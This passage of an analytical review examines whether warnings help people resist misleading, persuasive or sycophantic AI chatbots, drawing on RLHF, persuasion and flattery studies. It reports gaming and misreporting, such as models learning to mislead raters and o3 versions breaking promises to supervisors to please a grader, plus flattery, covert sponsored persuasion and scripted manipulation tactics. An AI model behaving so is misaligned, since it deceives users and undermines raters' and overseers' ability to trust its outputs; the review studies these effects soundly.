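The original authors replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate and meant to imitate people who cannot check a long source in the time available. They noted that the judges in earlier experiments could not read the whole story either, and that developers with limited computing power often truncate texts. They also said they had never prompted or explicitly rewarded their models to deceive anyone. They described the work as a model organism, a system built to display a fault so that researchers can study it.

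The reply is partly convincing, because raters often can't check a source, and a reward model trained on their judgments will miss some of the same errors. But the judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments could see which quotations a program had matched to the story, and this reward model had no such information. Wen and colleagues' own raters, who had the passage, judged about 59% of the answers correctly before the Chatbot Arena training, so a reward model that matched them would at least have been right more often than not. Hiding most of the passage from the language model is harder to defend, because a developer who wanted correct answers would try to avoid it. A model organism is also a more modest result than the demonstration of standard practice that the paper had offered.

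The human results still hold, because they don't depend on how the outputs came about. Motivated people evaluated these answers and programs and accepted many of the wrong ones. The claim that ordinary RLHF produces such outputs is now much weaker. The reading experiments support it very little, and the programming experiment supports it somewhat better, though its reward was a pair of easy tests standing in for human ratings. The human results matter more to whether wary raters resist misleading answers, because they show how people fare against a system with little knowledge that has learned to sound right.

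If the reading model had seen the whole passage, its wrong answers might have misled people differently. A model that lacks the relevant text has to invent evidence, which raters can catch by checking the source. A model with the full text could choose real quotations that favour the wrong answer, and these would probably be harder to catch, even for a rater who expected a trick.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses, an increase of 48%. In a marketplace test, the researchers also found more of all four kinds of misleading language they tracked: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering (misleading people with true statements). Approval and misleading language rose together, but counting such phrases does not establish that anyone came to believe something false.

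### The GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead and that this has happened in deployed systems, although they attribute it to feedback from users rather than hired raters. The best-documented example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, which generally looked good, and a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were more about tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, even though the company had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether a model could be released measured sycophancy.

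OpenAI therefore had to weigh a few subjective doubts against favourable numbers. It relied on the numbers and finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it saw that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. It later called the release the wrong decision. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

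This is a company's account of its own mistake, and it cannot isolate the effect of rewarding users' clicks because the update also included other changes. It provides more limited evidence about warnings. The testers were experts at a company that knew about the risk, and some sensed a problem but did not identify it as flattery. One possible reason is that a single flattering reply may just seem warm, and becomes suspicious only when the user gets the same response to every idea.

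The case also shows that detecting a problem is not enough if the people who detect it are overruled. In response, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to block releases over qualitative concerns even when user trials look good. Warning the users in the trial might have made some of them more critical, but it would not have changed how much weight the company gave to their approval.

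### Models that learn what graders reward

Newer training relies heavily on automated graders, and a capable model might learn to work out what its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. They trained copies of each version further on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. The copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a programming task.

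A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents had described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they had described one that rewarded honesty. The difference was much smaller for an early version, which broke it 40% and 24% of the time. The researchers found a similar trend for harmless coding style choices. Over training, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users or leadership, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little.

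The evidence comes from a single training run, and the grader in the documents was a program. If models treat human raters in the same way, they could learn to display the signs of honesty that warned raters have learned to look for and reward. Experiments with fixed answers cannot reveal this drawback of warnings.

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied how much of a grader's judgement a model carries over to new questions. In 814 training runs, small language models learned to answer short factual questions or to say "I don't know". Most of the graders were AI judges of varying strictness, and some had access to the correct answers.

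Judges' verdicts on single answers had little effect on how the model answered other questions. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question. On training questions, judges accepted wrong answers from the model trained on their own verdicts 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. Correct verdicts carried over just as poorly, and a judge's knowledge led to about one extra corrected answer per hundred new questions. So even if a warning made raters better at judging individual facts, a model trained on their verdicts might improve little on other questions.

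The form of an answer did carry over to new questions. A grader that favoured long answers made the model's answers longer in all eight runs that tested this. This may help to reconcile the study with Wen and colleagues' results, because a persuasive way of arguing can be used on any question, while a grader's mistake about one fact is useful to a model only when that question comes up again.

A grader's doubts about a whole kind of question also carried over to the model it trained, which matters for warnings that make raters stricter. At its normal setting, one AI judge accepted so many wrong answers that the model it trained never learned to decline to answer. Yue and Vance then raised the judge's acceptance threshold until it accepted as many answers as an answer key would. The resulting model gave a third as many wrong answers, and its overall score barely changed. But it declined to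 name 42% of the former states' capitals, such as Yugoslavia's, that it had known before training.

At the strictest setting, the judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct answers about such capitals in the training set, and the model then refused to answer questions about 98% of those it had known. It had not forgotten them, since it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly when the researchers prevented it from saying "I don't know". The problem did not show up in its accuracy or its overall refusal rate.

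Adding judges did not solve the problem either, because they doubted the same answers. A majority vote of five judges, at the same strictness, still made the two models refuse to name 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had previously named correctly. Human raters who had all read the same warning might also doubt the same answers. If the warning made them slightly too suspicious of medical answers, for example, a model trained on their single-answer verdicts could learn to avoid medical questions it would have answered correctly. Yue and Vance used only automated graders, so this remains a conjecture about people.

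## Experiments that warn people before an AI tries to persuade them

Psychologists have tested warnings about human persuaders since the early 1960s. In a typical experiment, they told some students that a speaker was about to argue against their opinion, told the others nothing, and later compared the two groups' opinions.

### How forewarning works with human persuaders

A common explanation for the effect is that warned people start arguing back, often before they hear any arguments. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo tested this in 1977 in two experiments where warned participants wrote down their thoughts before the message. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed*, put the effect at about three-quarters of a standard deviation in both experiments. The warned participants ended up further from the speaker's position than people who had received neither the warning nor the message.

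A later experiment, *Effects of Forwarning of Persuasive Intent and Involvement on Cognitive Responses* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1979), told some undergraduates that a message was intended to persuade them. Warned students thought of more counterarguments, had fewer favourable thoughts and changed their minds less. Wood and Quinn calculated that the warning's effect was 1.32 standard deviations when the message concerned students directly and 0.17 when it mattered less to them.

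People also need some idea of what a persuader is trying to do. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how consumers learn about marketers' goals and tactics and use this knowledge to judge both the product and the seller. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) defines persuasion knowledge as familiarity with common tactics together with assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve by them. A warning about an AI can inform people of its tactics or its goals.

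Wood and Quinn ran two meta-analyses covering several dozen experiments, one of opinions measured before the message and one of opinions measured after it. In the table, a positive number means that warned people moved towards the speaker's position, compared with the group named in the first column.

| Comparison | Effect of the warning, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Before the message, against unwarned people | +0.37 |
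| After the message, against unwarned people who also heard it | −0.38 |
| The same, on topics that affected people directly | −0.92 |
| The same, on topics that did not | −0.01 |
| The same, with a distracting task between warning and message | +0.20 (not significant) |
| After the message, against people who received neither warning nor message | +0.21 |

The first row shows, surprisingly, that the warning alone made people agree with a speaker they had not yet heard. This happened mainly when they expected an expert (+0.71), not a peer (−0.04), and the effect almost disappeared if the experimenter cancelled the message. Wood and Quinn argue that people who expect to lose an argument give way early to avoid feeling gullible later. This backfire effect should matter little for raters, because they judge an answer after reading it.

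After people heard the message, the warning reduced its influence in 94% of the comparisons. But it usually did not remove that influence, since people who received both still moved 0.21 standard deviations towards the speaker's position. This estimate comes from seven experiments with very different results, and it is not significantly different from zero under a model that allows for those differences.

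The other rows fit the idea that people resist by arguing back. Warnings worked when people cared about the topic, and failed when a distracting task kept them from thinking between the warning and the message. Resistance was about the same whether the warning told people only that the speaker wanted to persuade them (−0.45), only the topic and the speaker's position (−0.42), or all of this (−0.39). Hass and Grady (1975), in *Temporal delay, type of forewarning, and resistance to influence*, varied both the content of the warning and its timing, giving it either ten minutes before the message or just before it began. Across the three experiments that tested a delay, all on topics that mattered to the participants, a gap of two to ten minutes increased resistance by 0.34 standard deviations.

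Many of these experiments were small, and some compared groups of only ten people. The effects on topics people cared about ranged from −0.17 to −2.70, so the average of −0.92 is a rough guide at best. The speakers also delivered a fixed message, whereas a chatbot can answer objections as they arise.

This kind of resistance is also biased, which is a more serious limitation for anyone hoping to improve ratings. Warned people look for arguments that support what they already think, whether or not it is true. Wood and Quinn found no significant relationship between the effect of a warning and the strength of the speaker's arguments. With so few experiments this is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that warnings make people reject bad arguments in particular.

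### A short warning before a political argument

Orchinik and Rand applied these ideas to chatbots in two experiments. Their general warning mentioned mistakes and manipulation, and said that models may "present information in a biased or selective way, emphasizing one side of an issue." The specific warning also said which side the chatbot would take.

In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to use either facts or emotional appeals. Before and after the conversation, they answered four questions about housing and zoning on a scale from 0 to 100. They also chose whether $100 should go to a charity that opposes gentrification or one that favours zoning reform. The researchers averaged the four answers and the donation choice, which they scored as 0 or 100. The general warning reduced movement towards the chatbot's position by 1.81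 points (95% interval 0.74 to 2.89).

In the second experiment, 1,216 people each talked with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 questions from a national election survey, on topics including gun sales, the death penalty and import limits. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.23 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053), and the specific warning reduced it by 3.50 points (p = 0.046).

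Naming the chatbot's goal therefore brought no detectable gain over the general warning, which matches the older finding that different kinds of forewarning work about equally well. One plausible reason is that a chatbot arguing for one side makes its goal obvious within a reply or two, so people who have read the general warning can work out the goal themselves. But the estimates are so imprecise that the experiment could easily have missed a difference of two or three points between the warnings, almost as large as the effect of either one.

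#### A half or a quarter?

Orchinik and Rand combined the two experiments and reported that warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1% (95% interval 36.8 to 59.5). When they combined the results in points instead, the reduction was 2.06 (0.73 to 3.40). Unwarned people's attitudes changed by 8.42 points on average, so by this measure the warnings reduced attitude change by only about a quarter.

The two figures differ because one is the average of the percentage reductions and the other is the percentage reduction in the average. If a chatbot moves unwarned people by 2.5 points on one topic and 14.5 on another, and a warning takes 2 points off each, the reductions are 80% and 14%, which average 47%. But average movement falls from 8.5 points to 6.5, a reduction of only 24%. Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage for each of 32 combinations of warning and topic or style of argument, then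 averaged them. They did this because the chatbots were much more persuasive on some issues than on others, which is also why the two methods can give different results.

The weighting may have raised the average further. A meta-analysis gives more weight to more precise estimates, and when the estimates are percentages, luck can affect both their size and their apparent precision. Suppose a chatbot really moves unwarned people by 8 points and warned people by 4 on each of two topics, a reduction of 50%. By chance, the unwarned groups appear to move by 12 points and 4 points, while the warned groups move by exactly 4. The calculated reductions are 67% and 0%. If each group's movement has a standard error of 3 points, the usual formula gives the 67% estimate about 16 times as much weight, because its denominator, the unwarned group's movement, is larger. The weighted average is therefore 63%,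 above the true 50%.

The published figures do not show how much this happened. One hint is that the pooled effect was 8.3 standard errors from zero when expressed in percentages but only 3.0 when expressed in points, although both came from the same conversations.

The estimate that warnings reduced attitude change by about a quarter is also uncertain. It compares a reduction of 2.06 points with an average movement of 8.42 points, and the interval for that average runs from 0.50 to 16.34. The reduction is much closer to the housing experiment's result than to the others, which suggests that this larger experiment received most of the weight. The average movement may be weighted differently. The safest reading is that the warnings clearly reduced attitude change, by somewhere between a fifth and a half.

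#### What the scores leave open

Some of the measured movement was probably not persuasion, because people do not always give the same answer twice. Someone whose usual answer is 65 might click 75 the first time, and the chatbot would then argue for a lower number. If she returned to 65, the experiment would record ten points of persuasion, even if she had ignored every argument. The chatbot nearly always argued against people's first answer, so these returns to a usual answer mostly counted as persuasion.

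The comparison between warned and unwarned people is still fair, but the percentages are too small. If 3 of the 8.42 points came from people's answers drifting without any persuasion, the warning's 2.06-point effect would be 38% of the real persuasion rather than 24%. A control group that talked to a chatbot about something unrelated would have shown the size of this drift.

Another possibility is that some warned people changed their minds but were reluctant to admit it because they had just read that chatbots can manipulate users. The donation is harder to explain this way because it involved real money, but it was only one of the five answers in the housing experiment.

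Trust in generative AI fell by 0.83 points out of 100 after a warning, which was not statistically significant. The interval, from a fall of 2.35 points to a rise of 0.69, rules out a large loss of trust, but the warning might still have made people dismiss good arguments in the conversation that followed. Testing this would require giving the same warning to people whose chatbot presented accurate and balanced information. Orchinik and Rand did not do this, so their result shows that warned people resisted persuasion, but not that they were better able to tell good arguments from bad ones.

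### Labels on sponsored books

Warnings seemed to have much less effect when people were shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose one of 5,495 Kindle books, and they expected to receive the one they chose. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. A program randomly marked one in five of the displayed books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

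| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detected the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

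The last column gives the average accuracy of people's guesses about which books the system had promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias received a score of zero.

In the fourth group, people learned before they started that the chatbot would promote some products, and they saw a label beside each sponsored book. The warning and labels doubled their score for detecting the promotion, but they still chose sponsored books more than half the time. The rate at which people chose sponsored books fell by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

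This comparison is weaker evidence than a single randomised experiment. The researchers tested the unwarned persuasive chatbot in January 2026 and the labelled one in a separate study in February, so the two groups might have differed in more than the warning. They recruited similar people by the same method only weeks apart, so a large bias is unlikely, but differences between the groups could alone produce a gap of a few points.

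Labels probably helped so little because the chatbots persuaded people partly by putting them off the alternatives. The chatbots praised nearly all the sponsored books, but the tactics that best predicted a sponsored choice were adding caveats to the other books and describing them briefly and flatly. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. A shopper who sees a label can discount the praise for that book, but she still has not heard what is good about the others. The researchers had also asked participants not to look up the books online. In the labelled group, the chatbots sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

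The sponsored books were selected at random and might have suited the reader as well as any others, so choosing one was not necessarily a mistake. The researchers offered people a $1 bonus in place of their book, and between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. When people then learned the full purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in all three groups with a persuasive chatbot. It fell just as much among those who had seen the warning and the labels, which suggests that they learned something from the explanation that they had not understood from the warning or the labels.

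### Briefings before a conversation and alerts during it

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) compared warnings given at different moments. Its 150 participants planned a trip to Paris with a chatbot and then researched a presentation on social media. At ten of the 28 turns, the chatbot had instructions to manipulate them. It flattered them, favoured a brand, claimed human memories, slipped in a topic they had not raised, or encouraged something harmful. Each of these turns led to a decision, and the researchers counted how often people went along with the chatbot.

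The group that received no protection followed the steered advice 71.7% of the time. Two other groups read a briefing on the five tactics before they started. The group that only read it followed the advice 60.0% of the time, and the group that also wrote an example of a manipulative message followed it 59.3% of the time.

The remaining two groups had a cartoon dog beside the chat. A separate AI model controlled the dog and classified each reply. When the classifier detected a tactic, the dog barked, and a message named the suspected tactic and invited the user to reconsider. People who could dismiss the message followed the steered advice 53.7% of the time. Those who had to type a response before continuing followed it 63.0% of the time, although the researchers had expected this version to work best.

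Only the group with dismissable alerts differed significantly from the unprotected group (p = 0.004). The briefing groups came fairly close to significance (p = 0.073 for each), and the protected groups did not differ significantly from one another. The experiment had only 30 people in each group. It provides good evidence that dismissable alerts reduced compliance, but very little evidence that they worked better than a briefing.

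None of the warnings made people noticeably better at pointing out manipulation. Participants could flag any suspicious message, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. Afterwards, people who had seen the dismissable alerts did not report more manipulation than the unprotected group. They may have followed the prompts without thinking of the chatbot as manipulative, or not bothered to flag messages that the dog had already pointed out.

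One decision offers limited evidence on whether an alert can improve people's choices. The chatbot described one Paris hotel warmly and another in a single plain sentence, although the favoured hotel cost more and had lower Google ratings. Half of the unprotected group (15 people) chose the favoured hotel, compared with 13% (four people) of those who saw dismissable alerts. The study was small, and this was one of several decisions in it. Participants could also check the ratings and prices themselves, so an alert could direct them to real evidence.

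The other decisions are harder to interpret, because a suggestion that follows a compliment may be good. In the group that could dismiss alerts, the classifier detected about nine of the ten scripted manipulations per person but also flagged about four ordinary turns, so nearly a third of the alerts were false. The compliance rate covers only the manipulative turns, so it doesn't measure whether false alerts made people reject honest advice.

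### Telling people what a chatbot can sense

A disclosure can also change what people think of a persuader without changing how much it persuades them. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they had chosen. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received the measurements along with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Participants learned only after the first two conversations that the chatbot could access these signals.

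Before the disclosure, people rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it used the measurements (3.75 against 2.33). After the disclosure, ratings fell overall and the difference shrank to 0.33 points, which was not significant. But across all four conversations, people's attitudes moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position when it used the measurements, and this effect did not change significantly after the disclosure. One participant knew about the sensing but said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

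This is weak evidence that disclosure fails to protect people. The disclosure always came halfway through the session, so tiredness or familiarity could account for the lower ratings. With 24 participants, the study could also have missed a considerable change in the effect on attitudes. Still, it is a reason for caution about studies that only ask people how persuasive they found a message, because a warning could lower those ratings while people still changed their minds.

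### What could reconcile the results

The results conflict less than they appear to. The persuasive shopping chatbot raised the share of sponsored choices from the 20% expected by chance to 61.2%, a gain of about 41 points. The warning and labels removed 5.7 of those points, or 14%, though the reported standard errors are consistent with anything from no reduction to about 30%. In the Watchdog experiment, dismissable alerts reduced compliance by a quarter and briefings by about a sixth, though some people would have made the same choices without any steering. Orchinik and Rand's warnings also removed about a quarter of the movement, measured in points. All these warnings may therefore have had a similar, modest effect, which the larger political experiments were better able to detect.

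If the effects do differ, the older research suggests why. Orchinik and Rand's participants already had opinions on familiar issues, and the chatbot usually argued against those opinions. They knew some counterarguments, so a warning only had to prompt them to use these. Few shoppers have a prior view about which of five unfamiliar books is best, so most had no opinion to defend and few counterarguments to use. They resembled the people in the forewarning experiments whose topics did not affect them, and warnings had almost no effect on those people.

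Timing might explain why the alerts did slightly better than the briefings, if that difference is real. Someone who reads about five tactics and then spends 20 minutes planning a trip is like the people whom psychologists distracted after a warning, whereas an alert arrives when she is about to decide. Having to type a reply may also have distracted people, which would fit the weaker result in that group. Orchinik and Rand's warning came before the conversation and still worked, but their participants discussed a single issue for as few as three exchanges, with a chatbot arguing for one side throughout.

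A warning probably helps most when it gives people something to do. The alert about the hotels pointed people to a particular comparison they could check. The "Sponsored" label identified the favoured book but gave no reason to prefer another. Telling people about hidden sensors left them unsure what to look for in the chatbot's replies, and telling them which side the chatbot would take added little because they were about to find out anyway.

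These explanations are guesses made after the results were known. None of the AI experiments varied people's prior opinions or their access to evidence while keeping the warning the same. Orchinik and Rand found no significant variation between topics in the percentage reduction, but with 1,216 people spread across 15 topics, they had little chance of finding any.

Raters who judge answers on unfamiliar subjects are much like the shoppers, unless they can open a source, as people could with the hotel ratings. Raters with firm opinions are more like Orchinik and Rand's participants, and their resistance can do harm. Orchinik and Rand cite earlier research in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and they caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs. If a warning did make people argue back in such a conversation, it would help them keep a false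 belief.

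## Experiments that warn people about a flattering chatbot

Warned people usually resist a persuader by thinking of arguments for what they already believe. This helps little against a flatterer, who supplies those same arguments. To resist flattery, people have to argue against their own beliefs, which a typical forewarning experiment does not test.

### What flattery does to people's judgement

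Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common flattery is. They gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Forum users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined themselves in such a dispute and read one reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The AI either approved or disapproved of each person's behaviour. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings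 were after approval than after disapproval.

| Experiment | Belief of being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or neutral wording | +2.07 points (62%) | −1.34 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply attributed to a person or an AI | +1.55 points (43%) | −1.04 points (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.03 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. After disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after approving ones.

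These differences combine the effects of approval and disapproval. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The disapproving chatbot may therefore have caused some of the one-point difference in the live chat by making people doubt themselves.

People also rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and trusted the AI more.

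In the experiment that varied the stated source, people who believed an AI had written the reply trusted it less and rated it lower than people who believed a person had written it, but flattery influenced both groups about equally. This is only a hint about the effect of warnings, because naming an AI as the source doesn't warn people about flattery. It does show that people can think less of an adviser without being less influenced by it.

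People may also fail to notice flattery. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 students with little experience of machine learning debug two programs, each containing four planted errors. Each student used two chatbots, one that endorsed their misconceptions and one that corrected them. With the flattering chatbot, students corrected fewer of their misconceptions, relied more often on unhelpful advice and did worse on the task. Yet they rated the two chatbots equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they noticed no difference.

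Bo and colleagues designed the two chatbots to sound alike when a student's idea was right, and even the one that corrected mistakes might begin a correction with praise. Students could have told them apart only by knowing when agreement was undeserved, and novices don't know that. A warning about flattery would have given them a reason to distrust agreement in general, including agreement with their good ideas.

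### Advice that moves people away from their first leaning

An ordinary chatbot may do more good than harm, even if it flatters. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* with 1,500 people and 30 decisions, such as dividing money with a stranger, investing savings and estimating probabilities. Each person made ten of the decisions. They first said which way they were leaning, then chatted with an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one or none, and then decided.

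The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for people's initial leaning than against it. Yet compared with no chat, it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that AI advice would push people further apart. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. This is probably because it mentioned enough new facts and counterarguments to outweigh its bias.

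The more sycophantic version weakened this moderating effect, but even that version did not significantly polarize people compared with no chat. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found that users changed their opinions about equally often with four chatbots that ranged from objective to strongly sycophantic.

Conlon and Schwardmann's results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, since both teams found that extra flattery moves people towards the view they started with. But the teams compared the flattering chatbot with different alternatives, and their chatbots had different information to draw on. A chatbot can tell users things about investing that they don't know, but its only information about a private quarrel comes from one of the parties. In a quarrel, it therefore has less to offer besides agreement or a reminder that the other person may see things differently.

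This complicates the case for warnings. A warning could make people discount an ordinary chatbot's counterarguments as well as its flattery, and in this experiment the counterarguments mattered more.

### Three banners above a flattering chatbot

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) randomised the warning and used the same kind of live chat as Cheng and colleagues. The 2,610 participants each discussed a real conflict with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and not to suggest any action, such as an apology, unless the user asked about it.

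One group saw no banner. For the others, a banner stayed above the chat throughout, so nobody had to remember it:

- The AI banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The flattery banner identified the chatbot as AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The harm banner repeated the flattery banner and added that such behaviour has harmed people's relationships and well-being.

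The AI banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. This matters for policy because legislators have considered requiring such labels. The table shows the effects of the other two banners compared with no banner, in standard deviations.

| What people rated after the chat | Flattery banner | Harm banner |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust (belief in the chatbot's integrity) | −0.18 | −0.16 |
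| Performance trust (belief in its competence) | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Objectivity of its replies | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief of having been right in the conflict | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

The harm banner also lowered the rated quality of the replies by 0.14. Neither banner significantly changed how much people felt the chatbot understood, validated and cared for them.

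Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a flattering chatbot without reducing its influence on them, and may therefore create a false sense of protection. The change in perception is well supported, at least for moral trust. The claim that warnings don't reduce influence needs a closer look, because a result that is not significant may be too imprecise to reveal an effect.

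#### Which results show that a banner did nothing

Before the experiment, the researchers set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest improvement that would matter, where an improvement is a weaker belief of having been right or a greater willingness to repair. If the 95% interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more, the comparison would support the view that the banner made no meaningful difference. If the interval lay entirely on the side of improvement, it would count against that view. Any other result would be inconclusive.

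| Outcome and banner | Effect (95% interval) | Largest improvement in the interval | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief of being right, AI banner | −0.05 (−0.15 to +0.06) | 0.15 | Too close to call after rounding |
| Belief of being right, flattery banner | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | 0.19 | Inconclusive |
| Belief of being right, harm banner | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.02) | 0.20 | Inconclusive |
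| Willingness to repair, AI banner | +0.03 (−0.08 to +0.14) | 0.14 | No meaningful effect |
| Willingness to repair, flattery banner | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.17) | 0.17 | Inconclusive |
| Willingness to repair, harm banner | −0.01 (−0.12 to +0.09) | 0.09 | No meaningful effect |

Only two of the six comparisons clearly support the conclusion that the banners made no difference, and one of those concerns the AI banner, which did not mention flattery. The experiment was rather small for testing this. With about 650 people in each group, a comparison would have supported that conclusion only about three times in four, even if the banner had no effect.

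The flattery and harm banners are similar enough to combine. Assuming groups of equal size, the combined estimate is that the banners reduced people's belief that they had been right by about 0.085, with an interval from a reduction of 0.18 to an increase of 0.01. For willingness to repair, the combined estimate is an increase of about 0.025, with an upper limit of about 0.12. The banners probably did not make people noticeably more willing to apologise, but they may have made them slightly less sure that they had been right.

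The contrast between perception and influence is also less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The banners lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and people's belief that they had been right by 0.08 or 0.09. The effects on perceived objectivity are significant and the effects on belief are not, but the difference between them is well within the margin of error. Most of the changes in perception are smaller than 0.15. The p-values for the harm banner also look too low. An effect of 0.11 in groups of this size should give a p-value of about 0.05, but the paper reports about 0.01.

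#### How much influence a warning could have removed

All four groups talked to the flattering chatbot and none talked to an honest one, so the experiment cannot show what share of the flattery's influence a banner removed.

The published intervals from the earlier live chat imply that flattery, compared with disapproval, raised people's belief that they were right by about 0.63 standard deviations, lowered their willingness to repair by about 0.26 and raised moral trust by about 0.27. Measured against these rough estimates, the flattery banner removed about two-thirds of the extra moral trust but only about an eighth of the extra belief in being right. This supports the conclusion of Ibrahim and colleagues better than the raw figures do. But the interval for belief in being right allows a reduction of up to about 30%, and Orchinik and Rand's warnings reduced political persuasion by about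 a quarter, so flattery may be no harder to resist than argument.

The same comparison shows that the 0.15 threshold was high for willingness to repair. Flattery had changed this measure by only about 0.26, so a banner could have reversed half of that change and still counted as having no meaningful effect.

Even a perfect warning could not have removed all of the difference between the flattering and the disapproving chatbot. Suppose someone rates her own behaviour 5 out of 7 before the chat, and flattery would raise this to 5.5 while criticism would lower it to 4.5. A warning that made her ignore the flattery would leave her rating at 5, which closes only half of the gap. Neither experiment included people who did not chat, so we don't know how much of the difference a warning could remove. The banners may have removed considerably more than an eighth of that amount.

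#### What the banners would mean for training

For a company that trains on users' approval, how people perceive an answer matters more than what they do afterwards. Someone who clicks thumbs-down because of a banner gives the company a useful signal even if she still refuses to apologise to her sister. The harm banner's effect on rated quality was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of what flattery had added in the earlier live chat.

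Like any warning, the banner would reduce the reward for flattery only if it lowered ratings of flattering replies more than ratings of honest ones. The experiment cannot show whether it would, because nobody saw a banner above an honest chatbot.

### Why flattery might survive a warning

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warnings affect how people deliberately evaluate a chatbot, while flattery works by making them feel understood and cared for. Consistent with this, the banners did not change those feelings. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) also found that people preferred a sycophantic chatbot because they felt understood, not because its advice was better.

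But people may like a chatbot for one reason and be persuaded by it for another. In a 2025 study by Steve Rathje and colleagues, as described in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate peoples perceptions that they are better than average*, people enjoyed sycophantic chatbots because of the validation, but the one-sided facts changed their attitudes. Similarly, in the disputes that Cheng and colleagues studied, flattering replies were much less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so people finished the conversation without having heard it.

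That would explain why the banners had a weak effect, without assuming that users' feelings played a part. "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong" warns a user that the chatbot's approval is weak evidence that she was right, but it doesn't tell her how the other person saw her behaviour. If she was already fairly sure before the chat that she was right, the warning gives her no new reason to change her mind. A banner that asked users to describe the conflict from the other person's point of view might work better.

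Another explanation offered by Ibrahim and colleagues is the third-person effect, in which people accept a warning but think it applies to others. Dan Jurafsky, who worked on both the live-chat and the banner experiments, made a similar point in a news release quoted in HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026). He said that users know that models flatter, but not that flattery is making them more self-centred and morally dogmatic. If he is right, the flattery banner told many people something they already knew. The harm banner was meant to tell them about the consequences, but it did not clearly do better.

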